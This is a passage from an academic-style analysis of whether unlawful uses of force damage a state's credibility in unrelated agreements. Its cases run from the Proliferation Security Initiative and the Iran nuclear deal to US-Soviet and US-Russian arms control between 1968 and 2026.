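On 31 May 2003, just over two months after the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). Its members cooperate to stop and search ships suspected of carrying nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or related materials. France and Germany were among the founders, even though its main champion was John Bolton, an American official who openly opposed letting international institutions constrain the United States. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The United States was the resolution's main architect. NATO members also shared more intelligence on terrorism and set up a joint unit to handle that intelligence.

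Brooks and Wohlforth treat new agreements like these as the cases where the effects of a general reputation should be easiest to see. If the invasion had seriously damaged American credibility on every subject, France and Germany should have been slow to join a new American scheme for using force at sea.

Their decision to join the PSI is strong evidence against the idea that a major breach makes a state an unacceptable partner everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the more moderate view that a breach lowers trust somewhat, because the PSI required little trust. Its members endorse a set of principles and then decide for themselves when to act. France could sensibly have joined even if it trusted the United States less than before, as long as it stood to gain much more from American cooperation than it would lose if the Americans let it down.

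The size of the initiative is also weak evidence of trust. Brooks and Wohlforth report that more than 60 countries supported it and that it made it easier to search ships accounting for 60 per cent of the world's commercial tonnage. The tonnage figure combines the fleets of 18 core participants with those of states such as Panama and Liberia, which register many foreign-owned ships and had signed separate boarding agreements with Washington. Small states like these may have signed because they trusted the United States or because they did not want to refuse it.

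Brooks and Wohlforth anticipate the objection that the Bush administration chose subjects on which other governments already agreed with it. They answer that American negotiators shaped both measures to suit narrow American interests. They add that even if those interests happened to match everyone else's, the agreements would still show that a state with a spotty record can find partners who expect the shared interest to last. This is true, but it makes the agreements evidence of credibility based on interest, and we can't tell from them whether the partners' opinion of American reliability had fallen.

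Proposals that failed early, or that nobody made, are also missing from the record. Suppose an administration has ten ideas for new agreements, of which eight would have won support before an attack but only five would afterwards. If its diplomats sound out other governments and propose only those five, the record will contain five successes in five attempts. Brooks and Wohlforth recognize this problem, but reply that the Bush administration had little interest in building institutions from the start, so its small number of proposals need not reflect fear of rejection. That is plausible, but it leaves them with very few attempts to judge from.

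### Why China and Russia resisted sanctions on Iran

The Security Council is the hardest case for Brooks and Wohlforth's argument. After the dispute over Iraq, the United States struggled to persuade China and Russia to support substantial sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that the two governments may have seen Washington as a less reliable partner because of its earlier conduct at the UN, but think it more likely that China and Russia wanted to protect their business with Iran.

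The timing supports the commercial explanation, at least for Russia. Russia agreed in 1995 to complete a nuclear reactor for Iran at Bushehr, eight years before the invasion of Iraq. Brooks and Wohlforth's 2005 article attributes Russia's nuclear sales to Iran to profit and finds no sign that American unilateralism encouraged them. The invasion could have added to Russia's reluctance, but it cannot have been the original cause.

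Governments also had a specific reason to distrust the United States, which had used old resolutions to justify the invasion of Iraq. If they voted for a resolution on Iran, the United States might later cite it as permission to bomb. A government protecting its contracts would ask for exemptions for its own trade, while one afraid of another Iraq would ask for wording that gave no authority for force.

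Resolution 1737, which imposed the first UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, is consistent with both commercial motives and distrust of the United States. It exempted equipment for light-water reactors, the type Russia was building at Bushehr, and it was adopted under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers only measures short of armed force. Commerce therefore seems to explain much of the reluctance, but probably not all of it. Any distrust concerned how the United States would use a Security Council resolution, the same kind of commitment it had stretched over Iraq. Downs and Jones would have expected that distrust, but it is not evidence of any effect on trade.

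### Russia and the Iran nuclear deal

When Russia annexed Crimea, it was already negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme alongside the United States, Britain, France, Germany and China. Its negotiator, Sergei Ryabkov, said in an interview published by Interfax as *Russia against "higher ante" in Iran negotiations because of Ukraine events* (2014) that he did not want to use the talks to raise the stakes over Ukraine, but that Russia would retaliate in the talks if the West forced it to. He said Crimea mattered incomparably more than the talks, but that Russia had its own "fundamental, deep, and very well-defined interest" in them. An EU spokesman said that week that the crisis had not affected the talks so far, according to Ynetnews.

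The parties reached the Iran nuclear deal in July 2015. President Barack Obama said he had not been sure that Russia would keep cooperating despite the quarrel over Ukraine. He added that Russia had "compartmentalized" in a way that surprised him, and that there would have been no agreement without its cooperation (The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama and Putin*). Obama had worried that Russia would link the two subjects, but his remarks do not suggest that he had considered excluding Russia because it had broken its word to Ukraine.

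Western governments also gave Russia an important role in the Iran nuclear deal. In December 2015 a ship carried more than 25,000 pounds of low-enriched uranium from Iran to Russia, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. In *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* (2015), John Kerry called Russia's part "essential". He said the shipment had more than tripled the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one weapon, which had been two to three months.

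This required little faith in Russia's promises. Russia already had a vast nuclear arsenal, so it had little to gain from Iran's uranium. If it had sent the material back, international inspectors in Iran would have had a good chance of noticing. Russia could also veto the UN resolution that would lift the sanctions, so the other governments could hardly have left Russia out of the deal. The deal shows that a serious breach need not prevent cooperation when the offender's interests are clear and its conduct is easy to check.

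The negotiators did protect themselves against Russia in one respect. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto the return of UN sanctions. Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, said the United States wanted a procedure that did not need their votes. She feared a repeat of their vetoes on Syria, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Aims to Make Iran Nuclear Deal Immune to Russian, Chinese Veto* (2015). Under the solution, called "snapback", the Security Council had 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious violation to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no resolution passed, the sanctions returned, so a veto could not block them. Just Security's *Iran sanctions snapback Q&A* explains that any state in the deal could start this process until October 2025.

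Snapback protected Western governments against a Russian veto. A distrustful partner would demand this kind of safeguard, but a veto would have been lawful, so the demand does not show that they expected Russia to break the rules. The Moscow Times reported that Russia, China and Iran, for their part, wanted to make sure that Washington could not restore the sanctions alone if a Republican won the 2016 election. The report does not mention Iraq as a reason for their concern.

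It is unclear who proposed snapback. In 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Iranian minister Mohammad Javad Zarif had agreed on it with Kerry. Zarif called Lavrov a liar and said the idea had come from Russia and France (Iran International). If Zarif was right, Russia helped design a way around its own veto. Giving up the power to obstruct in this way can make a state's promises more credible, whatever others think of its record.

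After the Iran deal, Obama hoped Russia would help end the war in Syria, but Foreign Policy's *Washington and Moscow have found areas where they have worked productively together* reported that cooperation on Iran had not carried over to Syria or the Balkans. If that cooperation did little for Russia's relations with the West elsewhere, it is less surprising that annexing Crimea did little harm to the Iran talks. Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a harder test, because each side's safety depends on the other's compliance.

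### Doubt and punishment after 2022

The Arctic Council, in which Russia and seven Western countries discuss the environment and other shared problems, continued its work after 2014. Canada boycotted one meeting in protest at "Russia's illegal occupation" but said it would go on supporting the council, according to *The Arctic Council*, published by UArctic, a network of northern universities. Canada did not suggest that Russia would break its Arctic commitments. The council also set up new groups on science in 2014 and on the sea in 2015. Military contact suffered more. Russia stopped taking part in annual meetings of the Arctic states' defence chiefs, according to The World's *Arctic alternatives part II* (2023). *Crises and international cooperation* (2017), a study of the period, concludes that the Arctic states' existing interdependence helped preserve cooperation.

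Cooperation largely broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which Moscow called self-defence and a large majority of the General Assembly condemned as aggression. Several governments responded with what were, by their own account, linkage penalties. On 3 March the other seven members of the Arctic Council announced a pause in their participation in its meetings, saying that Russia had violated the principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity on which the council's work rested. They did not accuse Russia of breaking any promise about the Arctic. The G7 governments, which agreed later that month to withdraw normal trading terms from Russia, likewise spoke of holding its leaders accountable for the war.

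They gave a different reason for buying less Russian gas. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that month that the EU could not rely on a supplier that explicitly threatened it. The EU was also reducing its dependence where a Russian breach would hurt it most, which by Downs and Jones's test suggests that it doubted Russia's reliability. But gas and oil were Russia's main source of export income, so cutting purchases was also an effective punishment. Europeans had also seen Russia restrict gas supplies before the invasion, so some of their doubt came from its conduct in the energy trade.

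The much stronger reaction in 2022 is hard to explain by reputation alone. Russia had already shown in 2014 that it would seize a neighbour's territory, so other governments had less to learn in 2022 about whether it respected the ban on force. The biggest change was the scale of the war, which increased the danger to Europe and other governments' desire to make Russia stop.

### Whether power explains the pattern

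The United States in 2003 and Russia in 2014 were both hard to punish. In a survey of research on economic negotiations, Odell found no support for the idea that governments change their positions because of security disputes. He attributed this mainly to the producers, lenders and investors who would have to pay for such changes. He expected exceptions where the commercial stakes were small or war seemed imminent.

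American policy towards smaller countries provides such exceptions. The United States cut off Yemen's aid after Yemen voted against the first Gulf War. In 2004 it made a free trade agreement with Australia but refused one to New Zealand. Brooks and Wohlforth attribute the refusal mainly to New Zealand's position on the Iraq war and its 1985 ban on nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. American exporters had little to lose in so small a market. Governments therefore do link trade to security when they risk little economically. The Europeans may have imposed no penalties after 2003 only because they had too much to lose.

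The United States has used this power again since attacking Iran in February 2026. In *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform* (2026), Romero and Patrick report that President Donald Trump, angry that allies would not support the war, considered punishing them. He ordered 5,000 troops out of Germany shortly after its chancellor called the war a "humiliation" for the United States. The United States, accused of breaking the Charter, was penalizing its critics, so allies had good reason not to voice any doubts.

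Romero and Patrick describe doubts about American promises but trace them to other causes. They say that changeable American tariffs have made people question whether new trade deals will last, and that Trump's conditions on defending NATO members have weakened the alliance's credibility. In both cases they attribute the doubt to conduct in the same area, as a theory of separate reputations would predict. These are two analysts' judgments, however, and governments may see it differently.

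Power does not fully explain cooperation with the United States in 2003. France and Germany had already publicly defied it over Iraq and could have stayed out of the PSI without much further risk. They joined anyway, which suggests they wanted what it offered. But Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledged in 2005 that research on American bargaining power was inconclusive. Some case studies found that acting alone did the United States serious harm, and others found the opposite.

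To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study weaker states that used force unlawfully. The table shows what each explanation predicts for agreements unrelated to the attack.

| Explanation | After an attack by a powerful state | After an attack by a weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Reputations are separate | Cooperation continues | Cooperation continues |
| Reputation is general, but partners depend on powerful states | Cooperation continues despite doubts | Partners refuse agreements or demand stricter safeguards |
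| Partners trust the attacker as before but want to punish it | Cooperation continues because penalties are too costly | Partners withhold cooperation but do not ask for new safeguards |

The best test case would be a middle-sized state that had no Security Council veto or nuclear weapons and whose market its partners could replace. Researchers could compare the trade, fishing and loan agreements it signed before and after its unlawful attack. They would expect partners that had come to doubt its word to keep asking for shorter terms, larger deposits or more inspections after the fighting ended, and partners that only wanted to punish it to return to the old terms once it withdrew.

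## Arms control after invasions and bombing campaigns, 1968 to 2026

Among states that have attacked others, the United States and Russia, including the Soviet Union before it, have the fullest records in arms control. Both have invaded or bombed other countries while negotiating with each other over nuclear weapons. Downs and Jones, like those who argue that a state has a general reputation, expect an attack to damage trust in arms control, where even a small loss of trust can stop a state from signing. Attacks have often delayed nuclear agreements, but whether those delays support this expectation depends on what caused them.

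### Czechoslovakia, 1968

On 1 July 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and announced talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons and defences against them. In a letter that August the Soviet premier, Kosygin (1968), proposed that the talks begin in Geneva on 30 September. The White House scheduled the announcement of a summit for 21 August, but put it off after Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August to end its Communist government's reforms. Moscow said that Czechoslovak leaders had asked for help, which the government in Prague denied.

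President Lyndon Johnson still wanted to start the missile talks. According to the State Department's summary of the documents in its official series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, he told two advisers in September, including his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, to sound out the Soviet ambassador about opening the talks at a summit. In instructions attached to Rostow's *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Johnson said he would still consider meeting in early October if the chances of a good result were high. He feared that a failed summit would let Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate, accuse him of "selling the country out". He also wanted the ambassador to know how angry Congress was about Czechoslovakia. Johnson expressed no concern in the instructions that Moscow would cheat on a missile agreement.

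In a secret note to the secretary of state, *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Bohlen)* (1968), Charles Bohlen opposed a summit. He argued that Europeans would see one as condoning the invasion, and that it would convince the Soviets they could do almost anything and still have "business as usual" with the United States. This is an argument for protest and deterrence. Bohlen thought normal diplomatic channels could handle any agreement, including the date for the arms talks.

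Nixon won the election in November and let Moscow know he objected to a summit before he took office. His adviser Henry Kissinger then told a Soviet official that the new administration wanted progress on Vietnam and the Middle East before it committed to arms talks. This linked the talks to other disputes, not to the invasion. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, thirteen and a half months after the date Kosygin had proposed. The invasion caused the first part of that delay, and the change of president caused much of the rest. Moscow also took from June to October to answer an American offer to begin.

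The Non-Proliferation Treaty suffered a shorter delay. Senate leaders feared it would not get the required two-thirds majority before the election. NZPA-Reuter's *Non-Proliferation Treaty* reported in September 1968 that some senators would not support anything that looked like a willingness to deal with Moscow so soon after the invasion. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and others replied that nearly eighty countries had signed the treaty, so it was hardly a favour to the Russians. Nixon opposed ratifying it that autumn, but on 5 February 1969 he asked the Senate to approve it. His *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification* (1969) said that the request did not alter his condemnation of the invasion. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 15 on 13 March, while Soviet troops were still in Czechoslovakia, where they stayed until 1991.

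### Afghanistan, 1979

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty capping each side's long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. It claimed that the Afghan government had invited its troops, although those troops killed the Afghan president. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II. The White House (1980) said that the invasion, "in defiance of the United Nations Charter", had made it inappropriate to consider the treaty for the time being, but that Carter still believed ratification was in the national interest.

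The invasion was probably not the only reason the treaty failed. General Edward Rowny, who had represented the American military chiefs in the negotiations and opposed the result, recalled in the oral history *Edward L. Rowny* that the treaty had about 55 votes in the Senate, a dozen short of what it needed, and had been "dead in the water for several months". As an opponent, he had reason to think so, but the treaty's supporters made similar admissions. A newspaper clipping in the CIA Reading Room (1980) describes senators and officials disagreeing about whether the treaty could be revived, partly because they disagreed about how close to failure it already was. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes the opposition to fears that the Soviet Union could quickly add warheads to its large missiles. Some senators also doubted that the United States could detect violations, because in 1979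 it had lost listening posts in Iran that it used to monitor Soviet missile tests.

Carter revised his opinion of the Soviet Union after the invasion. Rowny recalled him saying that he had learned more about the Soviets in two weeks than in all the time before. He seems to have learned more about Soviet ambitions than about Soviet compliance with arms treaties. He still wanted SALT II, and both sides largely observed its limits although it never entered into force. They also held preliminary talks on shorter-range missiles in Geneva in October 1980, less than ten months after the invasion. President Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, kept to most of its terms until 1986. When he abandoned them, he cited Soviet violations of the arms agreements themselves.

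After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States continued to observe the limits in the unratified SALT II treaty, which suggests that it did not consider Soviet promises worthless. But it could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, so observing the limits required only modest trust. President Carter also punished the Soviet Union by restricting grain sales and boycotting the Moscow Olympics, though neither step protected the United States against a Soviet breach of any agreement.

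### Iraq and Kosovo, 1998 to 2000

In the next cases the United States was the attacker and Russia had to decide whether to ratify. START II, which the two countries' presidents signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads. President Boris Yeltsin sent it to the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, in June 1995, and the US Senate approved it in 1996. Duma deputies objected to some of its terms, to NATO's enlargement and to American plans for missile defence, and did not seem ready to vote until late 1998.

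On 16 December 1998, American and British aircraft began four days of strikes on Iraq. The two governments said that earlier Security Council resolutions authorized the attack, but Russia called it a flagrant violation of international law. The Duma postponed its vote on ratifying START II. In *Duma Drafts Resolution Then Postpones Vote on START II*, Cerniello quoted a Kremlin official, Sergei Prikhodko, as saying, "You can forget about START II ratification." Kudrik (1998) reported that one deputy, Alexander Shokhin, predicted the left would use the bombing to delay ratification further.

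The Duma tried again to ratify START II the following spring. Yeltsin submitted a ratification bill on 22 March 1999, two days before NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and deputies had set the debate for 2 April. Prime Minister Yevgeny Primakov was flying to Washington when he learned that the attack was about to start, and he turned his plane around over the Atlantic. He then asked the Duma to delay ratification. But the government still supported the treaty. Its foreign and defence ministers defended it in a special session on the Balkan crisis, and Primakov had warned ten days earlier that the United States would abandon the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, if Russia failed to ratify START II.

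Other nuclear cooperation survived. On the day the bombing began, American and Russian ministers signed an agreement that saved a roughly $12 billion deal under which the United States was buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Russia had been threatening to end the deal over money, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Strikes Against Yugoslavia Cloud U.S.-Russian Arms Control*. Russia's defence ministry said it would stop working with the Pentagon on the "Y2K" computer problem, which might have caused false missile warnings at the new year. But by December, Russian officers were sitting beside Americans at a joint warning centre in Colorado.

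The Duma approved START II on 14 April 2000, by 288 votes to 131, almost sixteen months after the first postponement. The bombing of Yugoslavia had ended ten months earlier, so it cannot account for the whole delay. Deputies had postponed the treaty again in December 1999 because it lacked support. The Communists, its main opponents, then held 35 per cent of the seats, but they lost ground in an election later that month. The Japan Times' *Russia votes for nuclear sanity* (2000) credited those losses with helping the treaty pass, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) blamed the long delay on both Russian domestic politics and American military action.

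The terms on which Russia ratified START II are more informative than the speeches. If the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 had made Russian deputies doubt American promises, they might have demanded new safeguards, but their main condition predated the strikes. It was that START II would take effect only after the US Senate approved a set of 1997 agreements, including some on missile defence. This condition appeared in a draft published on 9 December 1998, a week before the strikes, and remained in the law Vladimir Putin signed in May 2000. The Senate never approved the whole package. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, and Russia renounced START II the next day.

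### Iraq in 2003 and Georgia in 2008

The Moscow Treaty, which replaced START II, limited each side to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. The US Senate approved it unanimously on 6 March 2003, and the Duma was preparing to vote when the United States invaded Iraq two weeks later. Russian leaders condemned the invasion, and deputies postponed the vote. The deputies approved the treaty about two months later, on 14 May, while American troops were occupying Iraq, and it entered into force on 1 June. Putin had negotiated the treaty himself and controlled the Duma far more firmly than Yeltsin had.

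In August 2008 Russia fought a five-day war with Georgia. Russia said it was defending its peacekeepers and citizens in the breakaway region of South Ossetia, which Georgian forces had attacked. An inquiry commissioned by the European Union later concluded that the Georgian attack was unlawful, but that much of Russia's response went far beyond reasonable defence. In May 2008 President George W. Bush had asked Congress to consider an agreement allowing trade in civil nuclear technology with Russia. He withdrew the agreement on 8 September, citing Russia's conduct towards Georgia.

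President Barack Obama resubmitted the agreement in May 2010, twenty months later. Although Russian troops were still in South Ossetia, he told Congress that the situation in Georgia was no longer an obstacle and that Russia was cooperating enough on Iran. The agreement took effect in January 2011.

Nuclear arms talks resumed much sooner. In April 2009, less than eight months after the war, Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev ordered negotiations on a treaty to replace START I, the 1991 agreement due to expire that December. They signed New START in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed eighteen on-site inspections a year. START I had allowed more inspections, although each New START inspection covered more and there were fewer sites to visit. The war in Georgia evidently did not lead the United States to ask for much closer scrutiny.

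Bush's decision looks like a linkage penalty under Downs and Jones's test for distinguishing doubt from punishment. If Washington had doubted Russia's word, it should have been most cautious about missiles, where a Russian breach would do it the most harm. Instead it withheld a commercial agreement that Russia wanted and went ahead with the missile treaty. Bush may also have been responding to the many members of Congress who already disliked the commercial agreement because of Russia's dealings with Iran.

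### Agreements that continued

Governments have sometimes gone ahead with arms control agreements despite an attack. On 8 May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong and other North Vietnamese ports, two weeks before he was due in Moscow. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective defence of South Vietnam, which the North had invaded that spring. The Soviet Union, North Vietnam's main supplier, called the mining a gross violation of freedom of navigation but still received Nixon. On 26 May he and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, which included the ABM Treaty.

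Soviet leaders had responded differently to the earlier bombing of North Vietnam. From 1965 they put relations with Washington in what American diplomats called a "controlled" freeze, and in 1967 Kosygin told Johnson that arms talks could achieve little until the fighting in Vietnam and the Middle East was settled. They still signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, and the American ambassador in Moscow believed they did so because they could not afford an arms race in space. By 1972 they had more to gain from a summit, because SALT I would confirm that the Soviet Union was America's nuclear equal and Nixon had just visited China, the Soviet Union's rival. American conduct in Vietnam had not become more lawful, so Soviet interests best explain the change in policy.

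After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American and Russian inspectors continued to visit each other's missile and bomber bases under New START. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline, and in 2021 they extended it for five years. During the same period, the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by testing a banned missile, and left that treaty in 2019. American officials seem to have judged each treaty largely by Russia's conduct under it.

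New START's inspections meant that the treaty could survive a considerable loss of trust, so its survival after 2014 cannot show that trust was undamaged. The inspections are not evidence of trust either, since a government has more reason to send inspectors when it has come to doubt its partner.

India and Pakistan have kept up an even simpler arrangement through several crises. On 31 December 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of those sites every 1 January since 1992, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Pakistan, 2026).

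In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan. Pakistan called this an act of war, and the two countries fought for four days. India hit air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles", according to a Swedish research institute quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). There were rumours that India had also attacked a nuclear site in the Kirana Hills. India's former defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, later said that India had not targeted the site, but that a drone searching for radars might have come down there by accident (The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026)). On 1 January 2026 the two governments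 exchanged lists of nuclear installations under their agreement as usual, for the thirty-fifth time (News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026)).

India was willing to let the dispute affect other agreements. Two weeks before its strikes, it suspended its part in the 1960 treaty that shares the rivers of the Indus basin. But it had reason to keep the no-attack agreement, which protects its own reactors, and ending the exchange of lists would have hurt Pakistan no more than India. Handing over a list also takes almost no trust. The exchange is therefore evidence that enemies can preserve a useful agreement after a war, but it is weak evidence about whether either government believes the other's promises.

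### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale war on Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return, complaining that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The United States had broken off a separate dialogue on nuclear stability after the invasion but still wanted the inspections. In November the Biden administration was trying to revive talks on the treaty, as arms control specialists Lewis and Stein discussed in their podcast *New New START or New Finish?* (2022). Russia called off the meeting. In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was breaking the treaty.

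Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. He said the West could not both seek Russia's strategic defeat and expect to inspect its nuclear bases, some of which Ukrainian drones had attacked. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing data in response. Later that year it proposed talks on what would follow the treaty, but Russia refused to separate them from American support for Ukraine.

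Unusually, the attacker was the one withholding cooperation, as Russia sought to punish the United States for helping Ukraine. Putin's remark about the drones also suggests a genuine but narrow doubt about inspections, which he implied could help Ukraine find targets. The United States complained about Russia's conduct under New START itself, specifically the missing inspections and meetings.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Three months earlier, American bombers had struck Iran, and Russia had condemned the attack. His offer would have relied on American restraint without inspections, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack had destroyed American credibility in Moscow. But a government with a smaller economy would also want such an arrangement if it feared an expensive arms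 race.

Washington did not accept. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without any agreed limit for the first time in more than half a century. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue and that the Americans wanted a "better" agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

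The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. China has long refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) cites American estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each. China also dropped nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

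The Shenzhen declaration mentioned neither the war in Ukraine nor the one in Iran (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Although two of the three leaders had recently ordered attacks that most international lawyers consider illegal, the main public dispute by 2026 was about which countries and weapons a new agreement should cover. Trust may still matter when negotiators discuss inspections, which they have not yet done.

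### The promise to Ukraine

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed. It gave them up under the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994 in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. All three promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

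The bargain worried some Ukrainians long before Russia broke it. On 24 March 1999, the day NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, Ukraine's parliament urged the government to abandon the country's non-nuclear status. President Leonid Kuchma refused two days later. The vote mostly expressed anger at NATO, but Ukraine had only recently given up its nuclear weapons, and two of its guarantors were now bombing another country.

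Russia seized Crimea in 2014, although it had promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Putin argued that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, to which Russia had made no such promise. His foreign minister said that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, which the memorandum's text plainly contradicts. Putin's argument would let any government cancel its promises to a neighbour after a revolution there.

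In 1968 American officials had to judge whether the invasion of Czechoslovakia revealed anything about Soviet promises on missiles. Ukraine had more direct evidence, because Russia had promised not to attack it and then did. Any theory of reputation therefore predicts that Ukraine will doubt a similar promise in future. Ukraine had also given up its warheads permanently in exchange for a promise that Russia had to keep year after year. No inspection system could have corrected this imbalance, because inspectors can report that troops are gathering but cannot stop them.

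Ukraine's later demands show the loss of trust more clearly than anything in the American and Russian cases. In December 2024 its foreign ministry said Ukraine would accept no substitute for full NATO membership. When Ukraine and Russia agreed in July 2022 to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports, Ukraine refused to sign an agreement with Russia. Each country signed a separate document with Turkey and the UN, and joint teams inspected the ships in Istanbul. Enemies who don't trust each other can evidently still make a deal if third parties help administer it, although Russia left this one after a year.

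The United States and Britain did not attack Ukraine, and the Budapest Memorandum did not oblige them to defend it. Ukrainians have complained that the two countries promised too little, but that complaint is more about the memorandum's terms than about whether the two countries are reliable. Russia's breach of the memorandum in 2014 destroyed Ukraine's trust in Russia, but the United States, which was also a party, kept cooperating with Russia under New START and inspecting its missiles.

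### Doubt, politics or protest

| Use of force | Agreement | Effect | Reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | Strategic arms talks | Began 13½ months late | Not condoning the invasion; Congress; the election; later, Vietnam and the Middle East |
| Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Senate vote about six months late | Unwillingness to be seen dealing with Moscow |
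| Haiphong, May 1972 | SALT I | No delay | None needed |
| Afghanistan, December 1979 | SALT II | Never ratified; largely observed until 1986 | Breach of the UN Charter; need to assess Soviet intentions |
| Iraq, December 1998, and Kosovo, March 1999 | START II | Duma vote almost 16 months late | Anger at the bombing |
| Iraq, March 2003 | Moscow Treaty | Duma vote about two months late | Opposition to the war |
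| Georgia, August 2008 | Civil nuclear agreement | Withdrawn for 20 months | Russia's conduct towards Georgia |
| Georgia, August 2008 | New START | Talks ordered within eight months | None needed |
| Crimea, 2014 | New START inspections | No interruption | None needed |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Exchange of nuclear-site lists | No delay | None needed |
| Ukraine, from February 2022 | New START | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 | Western support for Ukraine; later, the scope of a new treaty |

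Most of these delays began as protests, though domestic politics explains much of their length. The Senate took up the Non-Proliferation Treaty after an American election, the Duma approved START II after a Russian one, and the nuclear trade agreement went back to Congress under a new president. People who already opposed a treaty also used an attack as a convenient reason to delay it. The two treaties that never took effect, SALT II and START II, were already in trouble before the attacks.

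These delays rarely look like serious attempts at coercion, since cooperation resumed while Soviet troops were still in Czechoslovakia, American troops in Iraq and Russian troops in South Ossetia. Governments seem to have wanted to show their anger for a while and then get the agreement they had wanted all along.

Officials seldom said that an attack had made them doubt the other side's promises. Diplomats might avoid saying this in public, but the American documents from 1968 were secret, and in them Rostow and Bohlen still wrote about voters, allies and appearances. Carter came closest to expressing such doubt. The terms of later agreements also suggest that such doubts were rare, because neither START II's main condition nor New START's inspections show much sign of a new demand for protection.

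American and Soviet officials already trusted each other very little, though, and a government with a poor reputation has little more to lose. Their treaties also relied on satellites and, later, inspectors, so that neither side had to take the other's word. The absence of new doubt between them may therefore be a poor guide to states that start with more trust or have weaker means of checking compliance.

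The attacks were also mostly on third countries. Moscow and Washington could each be confident that the other would never attack it as the Soviet Union had attacked Czechoslovakia or the United States had attacked Iraq, because both had thousands of nuclear warheads. Ukraine lacked this protection because it had given up its warheads.

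## Disarmament talks after strikes on weapons programmes

Russia's attack on Ukraine showed Ukraine that it could not rely on Russia's promise not to attack. A government is in a similar position when another state bombs its weapons programme and then asks it to accept limits on what is left. Both theories of reputation predict that the attack will damage the attacker's credibility in the talks, because both concern the same technology, so these cases cannot show which theory is right. They do show what a government with strong reasons for distrust will still negotiate about, and what protection it wants.

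### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs and that the strike was self-defence. But Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had found no violation there.

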